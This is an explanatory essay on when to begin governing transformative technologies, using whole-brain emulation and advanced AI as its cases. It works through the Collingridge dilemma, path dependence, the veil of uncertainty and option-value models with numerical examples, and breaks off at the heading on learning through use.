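# When to prepare the governance of transformative technologies: acting early under uncertainty, with whole-brain emulation and advanced AI as the main cases

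## What does it mean to govern a technology before it exists?

Technology governance is the mix of laws, standards, institutions and informal norms through which a society influences how people develop and use a technology. Most of it comes after the technology does, and anticipatory governance is the attempt to start sooner. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) follows the political scientist David Guston in defining anticipatory governance as a society's capacity to manage emerging technologies while that is still possible. This definition presupposes that the opportunity to manage a technology eventually ends. Scholars disagree about whether it does, and about what anyone can usefully do before a technology exists.

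### The technologies in question

The disagreement matters most for transformative technologies, whose effects on society could be comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky, then head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set that standard for AI in 2016. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, found it hard to apply because nobody had specified what "comparable" meant. They proposed that every transformative change is at least practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources available. Electricity meets this criterion because removing it today would disrupt hospitals and trade and probably kill a great many people. Nuclear weapons also meet it, despite their narrow use, because they changed how great powers calculate about war. For questions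 of timing, irreversibility matters more than size, because a society that can reverse a huge effect can regulate it badly at first and correct the mistakes later.

Whole-brain emulation (WBE) is software that reproduces the working of a particular brain from a detailed scan of it. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) distinguishes a simulation, which matches what a system does, from an emulation, which also matches the internal causes of that behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Nobody has yet emulated a mammal's brain.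 The largest piece of human brain that researchers have mapped down to the synapses, the junctions between neurons, measures about one cubic millimetre. Sandberg and Bostrom called WBE "only a theoretical technology" in 2008, and that is still a fair description for human brains.

Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems, both those in use now and those that developers expect to build. The definition does not require human-level thinking. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone preferred "transformative" to "human-level" because a system could upend a society without matching human cognition. Timing is more complicated for advanced AI than for WBE because some advanced AI systems already exist. A government writing rules in 2026 is doing so after people have started using some systems but before developers have built the ones that may worry it most.

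### The Collingridge dilemma

The standard statement of the timing problem comes from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes him: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time the need is plain, change is slow and costly.

The Collingridge dilemma combines two problems. The information problem is that a young technology keeps changing, and its effects show up only after people widely use products built with it and have rearranged their lives around them. The power problem is that by then many firms, workers and customers depend on the technology as it is and resist changes to it. Collingridge called this entrenchment.

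The car, whose history he studied, is a good example. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, millions of polluting cars were on the road before anyone began to reduce their emissions. By then, suburbs had grown along the roads and whole industries depended on petrol. Regulators could and did require cleaner exhausts, but they were in no position to question whether cities should depend on private cars at all.

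Some technologies entrench more deeply than others. According to Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Collingridge's hard cases included nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. These projects had long lead times, large units and heavy capital costs, and they relied on specialised infrastructure. Collingridge also described a "hedging circle", in which energy planners, afraid of running short, forecast generous growth in demand and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers then use more because supply is plentiful, so the forecast looks correct.

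In the hedging circle, some of what planners learn late results from choices they made early, so knowledge doesn't simply accumulate as control declines. *Social Control of Technological Risks* pairs Collingridge's argument with a related one by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters about natural resources such as fisheries. They argued that because nobody knows exactly how much fishing a stock can bear, political pressure leads officials to resolve the doubt in favour of more fishing. An entrenched interest can therefore distort the evidence about whether a remedy is needed, as well as block the remedy itself.

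The dilemma does not always hold, though. The same article points out that the United States and other industrial democracies have cut many kinds of pollution and kept the risks of many new technologies low. One reason is that new technologies often carry familiar risks. A new factory still emits known chemicals, and regulators can work out what those chemicals do without understanding everything about the factory. Civil aviation has succeeded for a different reason. Nobody can calculate every way a complex aircraft system might fail, but engineers build in layers of redundancy, and technically competent organisations run standardised equipment and learn from minor failures.

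According to the article, control is hardest when the mechanism of harm is new, when the harm depends heavily on how people and politics respond, or when the technology is a diffuse and weakly defined capability. Advanced AI fits the last description very closely. WBE looks like a case of a new mechanism, since no regulator has ever had to ask whether software can suffer. If that reading is right, the dilemma is more severe for these two technologies than for most of those that governments have managed well.

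Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, also point out that Collingridge was not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. Unless these terms are defined, anyone can explain any regulatory failure afterwards as a case of acting too early or too late. The dilemma becomes useful only when someone defines them by dates, or at least stages of development, for a particular technology. Collingridge did not think the dilemma hopeless, and his remedy was to favour technologies and decisions that people can correct cheaply.

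### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is the tendency of law to lag behind technology. In their edited collection *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) describe a gap that is widening because technology is speeding up while law slows down. Marchant's chapter documents exponential growth in computing power and rapid gains in reading and writing DNA, along with evidence that legislatures, agencies and courts had become slower over the preceding decades. Drafters of privacy law, for example, write for the data practices of the day, and the wording no longer covers those practices once they change.

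The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma require different remedies, though they are easily confused. The pacing problem is that law changes more slowly than technology. A parliament that could pass a statute overnight would not have this problem, but in the early years of a technology it still would not know what to put in the statute. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) treats the slowness of law as compounding the dilemma, which seems right, because a slow institution has to start work earlier, when it knows less. The paper cites generative AI, which produces text and images, as a case where many risks became apparent only after companies had deployed the systems widely.

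Andrew Askland, who wrote the introduction to the volume by Marchant and colleagues, objects to leaving governance until a technology nears the market, though he takes the proposal seriously. Law already covers the dangers of research itself, through review boards for human and animal studies and controls on hazardous materials, so perhaps everything else could wait until a company asks permission to sell a product. Askland replies that officials who begin learning at that stage will delay the product and add to the uncertainty around it. He also worries about lock-in, where the law may be unable to require a better design once other systems depend on the existing one, even if the better design was plainly available when the technology was forming.

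He also records the rebuttal that new technologies strain existing legal conventions, and that conventions about to become obsolete may be poor guides to how a technology should develop. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), on the global governance of AI, gives this some support by citing early efforts to regulate cyber activities as examples of over-extension. But the rebuttal is mainly an argument against binding law, and it gives no reason to avoid learning how the technology works.

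### Four kinds of preparation

Acting "early" can mean at least four kinds of preparation: gathering information, drafting preliminary guidelines, building standing capacity and making binding rules. These differ in how many resources they take and how hard they are to reverse, so disputes about acting early become confused when they treat them as one activity.

Information-gathering covers the measuring, monitoring, reporting and research done to improve later decisions. It costs salaries and grants, and funders can stop paying for it. Sandberg and Bostrom offer a model for doing it when the technology does not yet exist. They borrow Nick Szabo's idea of "falsifiable design", under which anyone who describes a theoretical technology should list its untested assumptions and experiments that would reduce the uncertainty. They answered the complaint that their study was premature by arguing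 that weak methods are better than ignoring the subject when the stakes may be extremely high.

Preliminary guidelines are non-binding or provisional rules that people write before they understand a technology or its risks well. For example, Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a principle of analogy for judging how researchers treat emulated animals, whose moral status is uncertain. A laboratory could adopt such a principle and drop it a year later without legal proceedings. Writing a guideline takes time, though, and its drafters lose some credibility if it turns out to be foolish. People may also keep following provisional wording out of habit.

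Standing capacity means expert staff, institutions and legal powers held in reserve. It costs more because salaries must be paid every year, whether or not anything happens, and a government that closes an expert office cannot quickly replace the skills it loses. *Social Control of Technological Risks* divides the ability to control a risk into technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. All of these are hard to improvise in a crisis. *The Sentience Readiness Index* argues that we should build this kind of capacity now in case AI systems turn out to be sentient, while their designs and the relevant institutions are still flexible, rather than wait for proof of consciousness. Existing institutions can also build capacity. Askland notes that the Daubert standard, which makes US trial judges responsible for screening expert scientific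 evidence, has driven many of them to educate themselves about emerging technologies.

Binding rules are laws or treaties whose breach carries a penalty. They burden everyone they cover, including people who would have done no harm. Repealing them takes another legislative majority or, for treaties, the agreement of other states, and firms that have invested in complying may defend them. Marchant gives an example of a rule that became outdated. The US Congress tied requirements for meeting air-quality targets to a particular ozone standard and made no allowance for changes in that standard, even though the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update it periodically. Once the agency did, enforcing the original requirements unaltered would have been absurd, and anyone who expected science to advance could have foreseen this.

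These kinds overlap. A law that requires developers to report their test results uses a binding rule to gather information, and it has some of the drawbacks of both.

WBE shows why it can be too early for a binding rule but not for gathering information. If a parliament decided in 2026 to require a licence for running an emulation of a human brain, the drafters would have to define such an emulation, and neuroscience does not yet provide an adequate basis for a definition. Zanichelli and colleagues note that "whole brain" has no standard definition, and for their own purposes they require a model to include at least 90 percent of the brain's neurons. No one yet knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs. Neurons and their connections might be enough, or it might also need hormones, the brain's non-neuronal cells and even individual molecules.

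If the statute borrowed the 90 percent threshold, it could require a licence for the simplified simulations that researchers have run at close to human scale to test whether computers can handle them. These simulations are harmless and copy no particular person's brain. The statute would not cover a faithful emulation of 85 percent of somebody's neurons, although such emulations are the reason for the licence.

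Gathering information avoids these problems. Zanichelli and colleagues could track the cost of reconstructing a single neuron, from an estimated $16,500 for the first wiring diagram of a nematode worm to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish, without deciding what counts as an emulation. Their figures will remain valid if the definition changes, and if WBE proves impossible, only a modest research budget will have been lost. Watching the field should not be expensive either, since by their estimate fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on its objectives. Some binding rules might also avoid these problems, because whether a measure is premature depends on how much its drafters need to know. A law on consent to brain scanning, for instance, does not need to define emulation.

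The claim to test is that information-gathering and preliminary guidelines should come before a transformative technology, because people have most influence over it while its future is still open. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) states that the best chance to shape a technology's social impact comes when people know least about what it will do. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) adds that in complex systems an early intervention based on thin evidence may prevent a harm that a later, better-informed one cannot. Early action has more leverage, meaning that a given effort changes the eventual outcome more, but this magnifies mistakes as readily as good judgement. The claim therefore covers only preparation that is easy to abandon, and creating standing capacity or binding rules in advance needs a further argument.

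## Why would influence be greater while the future is uncertain?

Path dependence is the usual explanation for why early action has more influence. An outcome is path dependent if it depends on earlier events as well as present conditions. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) illustrates this with an island where cars arrive at about the same time and drivers don't care which side of the road they use. At first they use both. When one side happens to get ahead, driving on it becomes safer, so more people choose it, and eventually everybody does. Either side could have won, but once everybody drives on the same side, paying a few drivers to switch would achieve nothing.

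The economist W. Brian Arthur attributes this to increasing returns, which means an option becomes more valuable to the next person as more people adopt it. Many technologies have this property because engineers improve them as they gain experience. Others have diminishing returns. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes more expensive as builders run out of good dam sites.

### How quickly influence fades

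Arthur's model has two competing technologies, A and B, and a long queue of buyers in random order. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. *Path Dependence*, Puffert's survey of the subject, gives example payoffs. Before anyone has bought either technology, a buyer who prefers A gets 10 from A and 8 from B, and a buyer who prefers B gets the reverse. The payoff from each technology then rises by 1 for every ten earlier purchases of it.

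At first everyone follows their own taste, so A's lead over B rises and falls at random. Once A is more than 20 purchases ahead, even buyers who prefer B do better with A, so everyone buys A and its lead grows with each purchase. This is lock-in, the extreme case of entrenchment. Arthur (1989) notes in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that standard taxes and subsidies cannot easily change the result.

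Before lock-in, one extra purchase of A raises A's chance of winning by 1/42, or about 2.4 percentage points. This follows from the standard result that, in a fair coin-tossing game that ends at an upper or lower limit (here 21 above or below zero), the chance of ending at the upper limit rises in a straight line with the current score. An extra purchase therefore has the same effect whether it is the tenth or the three-hundredth, as long as neither technology has locked in, and has no effect on the outcome after that.

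So influence in this model stays constant until lock-in and then disappears. Acting on the first day has no advantage over acting just before lock-in, except that nobody knows when lock-in will come. Lock-in takes about 440 purchases on average but can happen much sooner.

In a Pólya urn, by contrast, influence fades from the start. The urn begins with some red and some blue balls. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The share of red eventually settles, and its expected final value equals its starting value. With one red and one blue ball, the expected final share of red is 1/2, and adding a red ball before the first draw raises it to 2/3. With fifty of each, adding a red ball raises it from 1/2 to 51/101, or by only about 0.005. Raising it to 2/3 would then take fifty extra red balls.

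The outcome is also more random early on. An urn that starts with one ball of each colour is equally likely to settle at any share of red between 0 and 1. Adding an extra red ball at the start raises the chance of a red majority from 50 to 75 percent, so it changes the winner in one case out of four. In the other three, either red would have won anyway or blue still wins. An official who gave a technology a similar early push and later saw the hoped-for result could not tell whether the push had caused it.

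Influence also depends on which outcome matters. With fifty balls of each colour, an extra red ball hardly changes the expected share of red, but it raises the chance of a red majority from 50 to about 54 percent, because the final result will probably be close. Urns this full are seldom so evenly split, though. An urn that started with one ball of each colour and has grown to a hundred balls is equally likely to contain any number of red balls from 1 to 99. If eighty are red, one more ball of either colour has almost no effect on which colour ends up in the majority.

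Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, shows how long an early choice can last. According to Puffert, the engineer George Stephenson used a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches because he knew it from coal tramways near Newcastle. Engineers have mostly favoured a broader gauge. But new lines had to connect with existing ones, and Stephenson's gauge is now used on over half of the world's railway routes.

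Economists disagree about how often lock-in does serious harm. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue that people who can foresee a bad outcome and coordinate their choices will avoid it if doing so is worth the cost. They dispute the most famous example, the QWERTY keyboard, citing ergonomic studies that found an advantage of at most 2 to 6 percent for the rival Dvorak layout. Puffert replies that in the cases that interest economists, people usually cannot foresee the payoffs, and that lock-in may happen before anyone learns them. This is a good reply, but it also raises a problem for governments that hope to intervene early, because if buyers and sellers cannot tell which technology will turn out better, officials probably can't either.

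### Few actors and small vested interests

Few people work on a young technology, and few would lose from changing it. Stephenson needed hardly anyone's agreement to keep his railway gauge. By Arthur's account, petrol cars gained their decisive advantage over steam cars in North America between 1896 and 1898, after one or two petrol designs became temporarily superior and manufacturers such as Ransom Olds switched to them. Switching a few years later would have meant abandoning factories.

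WBE is still at this stage. So few people work on it that a handful of funders could set the conditions for most of the research. A group that small could not do the same for advanced AI, which already has large developers, investors and customers.

Having few interested parties also has disadvantages. Before a technology is in use, there are no injured users to demand rules, and most of the people who understand it well enough to advise a government are building it. Regulators also compete with firms for early influence. Arthur assumes that nobody owns or promotes either technology, but Liebowitz and Margolis point out that an owner could sell below cost at first to attract early buyers, then raise the price. In the urn, if a regulator adds a red ball at the start and a firm adds a blue one, the expected share of red remains 1/2.

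### The veil of uncertainty

Rules are also easier to agree on when nobody knows whom they will favour. The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan call this condition the veil of uncertainty. Oran Young (1991), in *Political leadership and regime formation*, distinguishes it from the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people do not know their own roles in society. Behind the veil of uncertainty, people know who they are but find it hard to predict how an institution will affect their interests over time.

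Brennan and Buchanan attribute this uncertainty to rules covering many cases and lasting a long time. A dairy farmer will probably oppose a cut in milk price supports but might accept a general rule against political interference in any prices, because the rule's effect on the farm is much harder to work out. They argue that people in this position concentrate on avoiding disastrous outcomes and tend to settle on arrangements they could accept wherever they ended up.

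This matters for international rules because states generally have to consent to them. Young (1989), in *The politics of international regime formation*, asks why states manage to create institutions for some cross-border problems but not for other, seemingly similar ones, and explains the difference with a model of "institutional bargaining". The veil of uncertainty probably helps states agree, but nobody knows how much. Econlib's *Rules for Non-Radicals*, a commentary on Brennan and Buchanan, accepts that uncertainty substantially widens the scope for agreement on rules but leaves open whether this is enough for unanimity.

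Brennan and Buchanan were writing about constitutions, and a new technology does not always come with a veil of uncertainty. WBE probably does, since no government can know whether its companies would own the emulations or lose business to them. There is less of this uncertainty with advanced AI, because governments know which countries have the leading developers and can guess who would lose from a limit on the most capable systems.

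The veil also has less effect on preliminary guidelines than on binding rules. Signatories can predict fairly well how a guideline that expires in two years will affect them, but not how a treaty meant to last fifty years will. If the guideline is voluntary, a party can also leave once it learns that it is losing.

More knowledge can also make agreement easier. Young notes that in the ozone negotiations, growing acceptance in Germany of the scientific case against chlorofluorocarbons helped break up the country's common position with Britain and France. This benefited the United States. A negotiator who relied on uncertainty to bring the parties together would have wanted less of the research that helped change Germany's position.

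### Defaults and vocabulary

The first people to work on a technology also choose its units, categories and procedures, which later users often copy. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, partly explains why. Shared experience gives people consistent expectations about one another, so they can coordinate without anyone directing them. A convention can survive even if few people think it is the best one, because each person expects the others to keep following it. Arthur adds that when standards compete, expectations about which will win can become self-fulfilling even if they have little basis.

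QWERTY may have spread in this way. In Paul David's account, as Puffert reports it, schools and manuals happened to teach eight-finger touch typing on QWERTY first. Offices bought the machines that trained typists could use, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout. Liebowitz and Margolis suggest that manufacturers could have offered training on other keyboards, but do not show that any did so when QWERTY became dominant.

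A definition could spread in a similar way. A funding agency could copy the 90 percent threshold from Zanichelli and colleagues into a grant condition, a professional body could copy it from there, and a parliament might eventually put it into a statute, because drafters find it easier to cite an existing number than to defend a new one. Sandberg has a similar concern about moral categories becoming fixed before anyone has examined them.

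*Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) extended the economists' idea to politics. But definitions are probably easier to change than equipment. A train cannot run on track of the wrong gauge, whereas two laboratories can use different definitions of an emulation for years without much trouble. A definition becomes hard to change mainly after someone attaches money or legal duties to it. Preliminary guidelines can therefore limit the danger by labelling their definitions as provisional and giving the reasons for them.

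### Does uncertainty itself create leverage?

In *The Goldilocks zone of governing technology*, Meckel, Hacker and colleagues (2025) treat uncertainty as an advantage in its own right, calling it "a generative force" in the governance of quantum computing. They propose a Quantum Risk Simulator, software that would give regulators changing probability distributions instead of fixed risk scores. Regular updating is sensible, though they present the simulator only as a conceptual example. It would help regulators cope with uncertainty, but that is no reason to think uncertainty increases their influence.

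Arthur's island shows that leverage can exist without uncertainty. On the day the cars arrive, an official could announce that everyone must drive on the left, and drivers would probably comply because none has a habit to break. The official would have great leverage even if they knew exactly what the consequences would be. Uncertainty does not guarantee leverage either, since next month's weather is uncertain but people can do little to change it.

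Early in a technology's life, people have made few commitments to it, so its future is both hard to predict and easy to influence. Research reduces the uncertainty without creating new commitments, so it doesn't reduce people's influence. They lose influence as they adopt the technology and build around it. The practical question is whether they learn about the technology faster than they commit to it.

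A simple formula sets the greater leverage of early action against its greater risk of mistakes:

value = L × (2p − 1) × S

L is the leverage of an intervention, p is the chance that it pushes in the right direction, and S is the stakes. If the intervention pushes in the right direction, society gains L × S, and if not, society loses the same amount. Weighting the gain by p and the loss by 1 − p gives an expected value of L × S × (2p − 1). When p is 0.5, the intervention is worth nothing on average, however great its leverage, and when p is below 0.5, it does harm on average.

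Suppose, for illustration, that early action has a leverage of 0.5 and a 0.55 chance of being right. Its value is 0.5 × 0.1 × S, or 0.05S. Late action has a leverage of 0.1, but by then people know much more, and the chance of being right is 0.9. Its value is 0.1 × 0.8 × S, or 0.08S. Late action is better here despite having a fifth of the leverage. Early action would be better if its chance of being right were above 0.58.

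The stakes cancel out of this comparison because a larger S raises the value of early and late action in the same proportion. A technology's importance justifies spending more effort on it overall, but an argument for acting early has to rest on L and p, even though people often cite importance as the reason.

Information is worth more early for the same reason that mistakes do more harm then. Raising p from 0.55 to 0.65 early on increases the value from 0.05S to 0.15S, a gain of 0.1S, while the same increase in p later would add only 0.02S. This supports gathering information early more strongly than it supports acting early, though early research may raise p less because there is little to observe.

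Measures that people can correct also have an advantage. If people later undo half of the damage from early action that turns out to be wrong, the value of acting early in the example rises from 0.05S to about 0.16S, twice that of acting late. This assumes that they leave the good effects alone. But a laboratory that can drop a foolish guideline can also drop a good one that is inconvenient, and if people undo half of the good effects as well, the value falls to 0.025S.

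David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, reaches a similar conclusion without the formula. He wants governments to improve the information people use to choose technologies and to keep markets from committing too soon. He rejects the idea that governments should pick winning technologies to correct for path dependence. The case for delaying commitment depends on option value, which needs its own calculation.

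### Do early effects last?

Early influence matters only if its effects last. Writers on the very long-run future use the term "washing out" for later events gradually erasing the effects of what people did at the start. Economists have a precise version of this idea: they call a process ergodic if different early events eventually lead to the same long-run result.

In Arthur's model, when returns are diminishing, buyers switch to the other technology whenever one gets too far ahead, so the market ends up evenly divided regardless of who bought first. Two technologies can also share a market if their increasing returns run out. Ring and mule machines shared the cotton-spinning market into the twentieth century because each suited different grades of cotton.

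If early effects fade, the case for early action weakens quickly. Suppose the early measure in the example loses 5 percent of its effect each year and the outcome that matters is thirty years away. About 21 percent of the effect would remain by then, so L drops from 0.5 to roughly 0.11. Early action would then need to be right about 87 percent of the time to match late action. Fading is a more serious problem for WBE, which may be decades away, than for advanced AI.

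Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's irreversibility criterion answers only part of this objection, because a technology can be permanent even if its early governance has no lasting effect. Society cannot practically undo electrification, but the first rules about electricity may no longer matter.

The better reply is that later corrections usually have to work with what already exists. David describes people coping with old decisions through patches, reforms and retraining, and he calls the result progress in a local sense. His example is the year 2000 problem, when programmers had to repair existing software that might malfunction because of its date format. The repairs largely removed the worst effect of the early choice of format, but that choice still determined what the repairs involved and how much they cost.

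Lasting effects can also be small. If Liebowitz and Margolis are right about the ergonomic studies, the QWERTY layout has survived for well over a century with little disadvantage to typists. Someone who wants to act early should therefore ask whether the choice will last and whether the alternatives differ enough to matter. One cannot answer these questions for a particular technology from the urn or Arthur's model. Arthur said that economists had yet to prove that his results applied to the actual economy.

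### When is it still early?

In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt note that Collingridge's use of "early" and "late" is vague, which is also a problem for the leverage argument. They connect the vagueness with a model of innovation in which science leads to products in a fixed sequence and outsiders then try to control the result. Real innovation has feedback between those stages, and researchers help to shape a technology from within, so there may be no single moment when a technology changes from early to late.

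Commitments are a better measure of how early it is than dates. In Arthur's model, it is early until one technology's lead is large enough that everybody chooses it regardless of their own preferences. Nobody can observe that threshold directly in a real market, but people can track the number of users, the cost of switching and the other products that depend on a design. It may be late for one decision about a technology and early for another. For example, restricting AI systems that businesses already rely on would disrupt far more commitments than writing rules for future systems.

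### Crises that reopen the question

Crises can reopen questions that seemed closed, so leverage does not always decline steadily. The political scientist John Kingdon called a short period in which a recognised problem, an available proposal and favourable politics coincide a "policy window". Scholars of institutions use "critical juncture" for a rarer period in which decisions set an institution's course for a long time. A major accident could give a government more influence over an established technology than it had held for years.

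This weakens the argument for making rules early but strengthens the one for preparing them. In Kingdon's account, advocates develop proposals in advance and wait for a window, since it may close before anyone can write a good proposal from scratch. To illustrate with the formula what preparation might add, suppose a crisis raises leverage to 0.4. Acting is then worth 0.16S with a tested draft that has a 0.7 chance of being right, but 0.04S with a hurried measure that has a 0.55 chance. The hurried measure is worth half as much as the late action in the earlier example.

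But a government cannot count on such an opening. Voters may never pay attention without an accident, and the first serious accident with a transformative technology might be irreversible. Even if an opening comes, the most complete draft available may be one that an industry or a ministry wrote years earlier for its own purposes.

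## When does waiting for more information pay?

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Two economics papers of 1974 gave the idea its standard form. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards. They showed that a planner should count the lost choice as a cost of development, on top of the ordinary costs. In *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Claude Henry similarly found that a planner who replaces every uncertain payoff with its average will make irreversible choices too readily.

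Neither result requires the planner to dislike risk. If the planner leaves the area alone and later learns that it has little natural value, a developer can still build there, but once the developer has built, the planner can no longer act on learning that the area was precious.

### A two-period example

Suppose a new technology has a 0.8 chance of being safe. Each period of full use yields +10 if it is safe and −30 if it is harmful, so one period is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average. There are two periods, and they count equally.

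If society adopts the technology everywhere now and can never withdraw it, the expected total is 4, which is positive, so the rollout would pass a simple cost-benefit test. Suppose, however, that researchers can find out during the first period whether the technology is safe, without anybody using it. A society that waits gets nothing in the first period. In the second, it adopts the technology only if it is safe, which yields 10 with a probability of 0.8. The expected total from waiting is therefore 8, twice that of the irreversible rollout.

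If society can withdraw the technology after one period, it should start at once. It gets 2 on average in the first period and 8 in the second, or 10 in total.

| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible rollout now | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Wait, learn, adopt only if safe | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Rollout that society can withdraw | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Wait without learning, then adopt | 0 | 2 | 2 |
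| One-tenth trial that reveals the truth | 0.2 | 8 | 8.2 |

By waiting, society gives up the 2 it would have gained in the first period but avoids a one-in-five chance of losing 30 in the second, an expected loss of 6. With these payoffs, waiting is better than the irreversible rollout whenever the chance of harm is above one in seven.

Most real rollouts are partly reversible. If society has a chance w of successfully withdrawing a harmful technology, the rollout is worth 4 + 6w, which beats waiting only if w is above two-thirds. A government that favours early use because it expects to be able to change course later should be able to explain why its chance of doing so is above two-thirds.

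The length of the commitment matters too. If the technology would stay in use for ten periods, an immediate, irreversible rollout is worth 20, while waiting one period to learn the truth is worth 72. Waiting up to seven periods is still better than rolling out immediately, but waiting eight is worse.

### What information is worth

The value of information is how much better someone expects to do with it than without it. A society that waits but learns nothing will adopt the technology in the second period and get 2 on average. If it learns the truth, it gets 8, so the information is worth 6. A society that has already made an irreversible commitment gains nothing from the same information, because it can no longer act on it.

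A government choosing between waiting and an irreversible rollout should therefore pay at most 4 for the research, the difference between 8 and 4. It should pay nothing for a study that could not change its decision. For example, if "harmful" meant a gain of 1 per period instead of a loss of 30, society would adopt the technology whatever the researchers found. The same test applies to monitoring. Tracking the falling cost of reconstructing a neuron helps a government only if some decision about WBE depends on that cost.

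Imperfect research can still justify waiting. Suppose the research has a one-in-three chance of detecting a harmful technology and never raises a false alarm, and society adopts the technology unless the research detects harm. Waiting is then worth 4, the same as the irreversible rollout. Any higher chance of detection makes waiting the better choice, and each additional ten percentage points adds 0.6 to its value.

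Greater uncertainty makes waiting more attractive even if the average payoff stays the same. If the payoffs were +20 and −70, one period of use would still be worth 2 on average and the irreversible rollout would still be worth 4, but waiting would be worth 16. Tewari (2026) found the same pattern for firms deciding when to install AI systems in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*. Tewari is a venture investor, and his model leaves out harm to society.

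All this assumes that time and research reveal the truth. If people can learn only by using the technology, they learn nothing by waiting, and waiting is worth 2, less than the irreversible rollout. A small trial can make caution the better choice again. If a trial at one-tenth scale reveals the truth, it is worth 0.2 in the first period and 8 in the second, for a total of 8.2 if society can end the trial. If the trial users could not give the technology up, the total would fall to 7.6, still nearly twice the value of a full irreversible rollout. Under Tewari's rule, such a pilot is better than waiting exactly when the information it provides is worth more than what is lost by running it.

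### Rules can be irreversible too

The same reasoning applies to rules that are hard to repeal. Suppose a licensing law has a 0.8 chance of suiting the technology, and would bring +10 per period if it did and −30 if it did not. Over two periods, a law that parliament could never repeal is worth 4. Waiting one period to learn whether the law fits, and passing it only if it does, is worth 8. Passing it now is worth 10 if it expires after one period unless parliament renews it. An adaptive rule, like a technology that society can withdraw, can be tried now and dropped if it turns out badly.

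The two kinds of irreversibility also interact. In the original example, banning the technology forever is worth 0, which is worse than rolling it out irreversibly. Banning it for one period while researchers study it is worth 8 only if parliament lifts the ban once the researchers find the technology safe. If the chance of that is r, the temporary ban is worth 8r, so it beats the irreversible rollout only if parliament is more likely than not to lift it. Producers of the older technology would have a reason to oppose lifting the ban.

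"Waiting for evidence" can therefore mean opposite policies. A government that waits before allowing the technology gets 8. A government that waits before regulating it, while firms adopt it irreversibly, gets 4, because it discovers any harm too late to respond. Opponents of early regulation and opponents of early deployment can both appeal to option value. They disagree about whether regulation or deployment would be harder to undo, and about whether anybody learns during the delay.

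Postponing deployment of whole-brain emulation loses nothing yet, because there is nothing to deploy. Postponing a detailed statute loses little for the same reason. Delaying advanced AI, however, gives up benefits that people could have now, while using it makes them dependent on systems whose risks they have not finished studying.

### When learning comes with time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, extend this reasoning from two periods to a growing economy with many sectors. Each sector can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses across many sectors, which they call a "disaster". If that happens, some sectors will be unable to switch back to the old technology.

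In one model, society doesn't know at first whether a new technology will cause a disaster. Each year without one lowers the probability that it will, by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Society should therefore adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where the damage would be smallest. Adoption is typically slow at first and speeds up as disaster becomes less likely.

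In a numerical example from the working paper, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), the chance that a disaster will ever come is 20 percent, and if one is coming it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors using the new technology could not switch back, and the damage in each would be between one and five times its output. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one will ever come falls from 20 to about 8 percent, and after 40 years it falls to about 3 percent.

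The old technology grows by 2 percent a year. Full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 percent.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, faster growth is a reason to adopt a technology more slowly. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so damage grows along with the benefits. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a few years' delay loses a smaller share of them.

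Faster growth does not delay adoption in every sector. Putting the paper's figures into its adoption rule shows the first sectors switching after about 9 years with the faster technology and about 18 with the slower one. A better technology is worth trying sooner in the safest sectors, but its spread to the dangerous ones should take longer. The published article's abstract, unlike the working paper's, limits the growth result to cases where the damage is large.

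In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it causes. A separate tax for each sector could correct this, but the government would need to know the likely damage in every sector. A cruder policy would bar the technology from the most dangerous sectors for a fixed time and leave the others free to use it. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some policy of this kind is better than no regulation if firms bear less than the full damage in every sector and the sectors are otherwise alike.

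Their conclusion depends on the assumption that society learns at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. They defend this mainly as a simplification, and add that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is in full use. Such early recognition is plausible for an AI system's ability to write malicious code, which researchers can test in a laboratory, but much less plausible for AI's effect on wages or elections.

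### When learning comes with use

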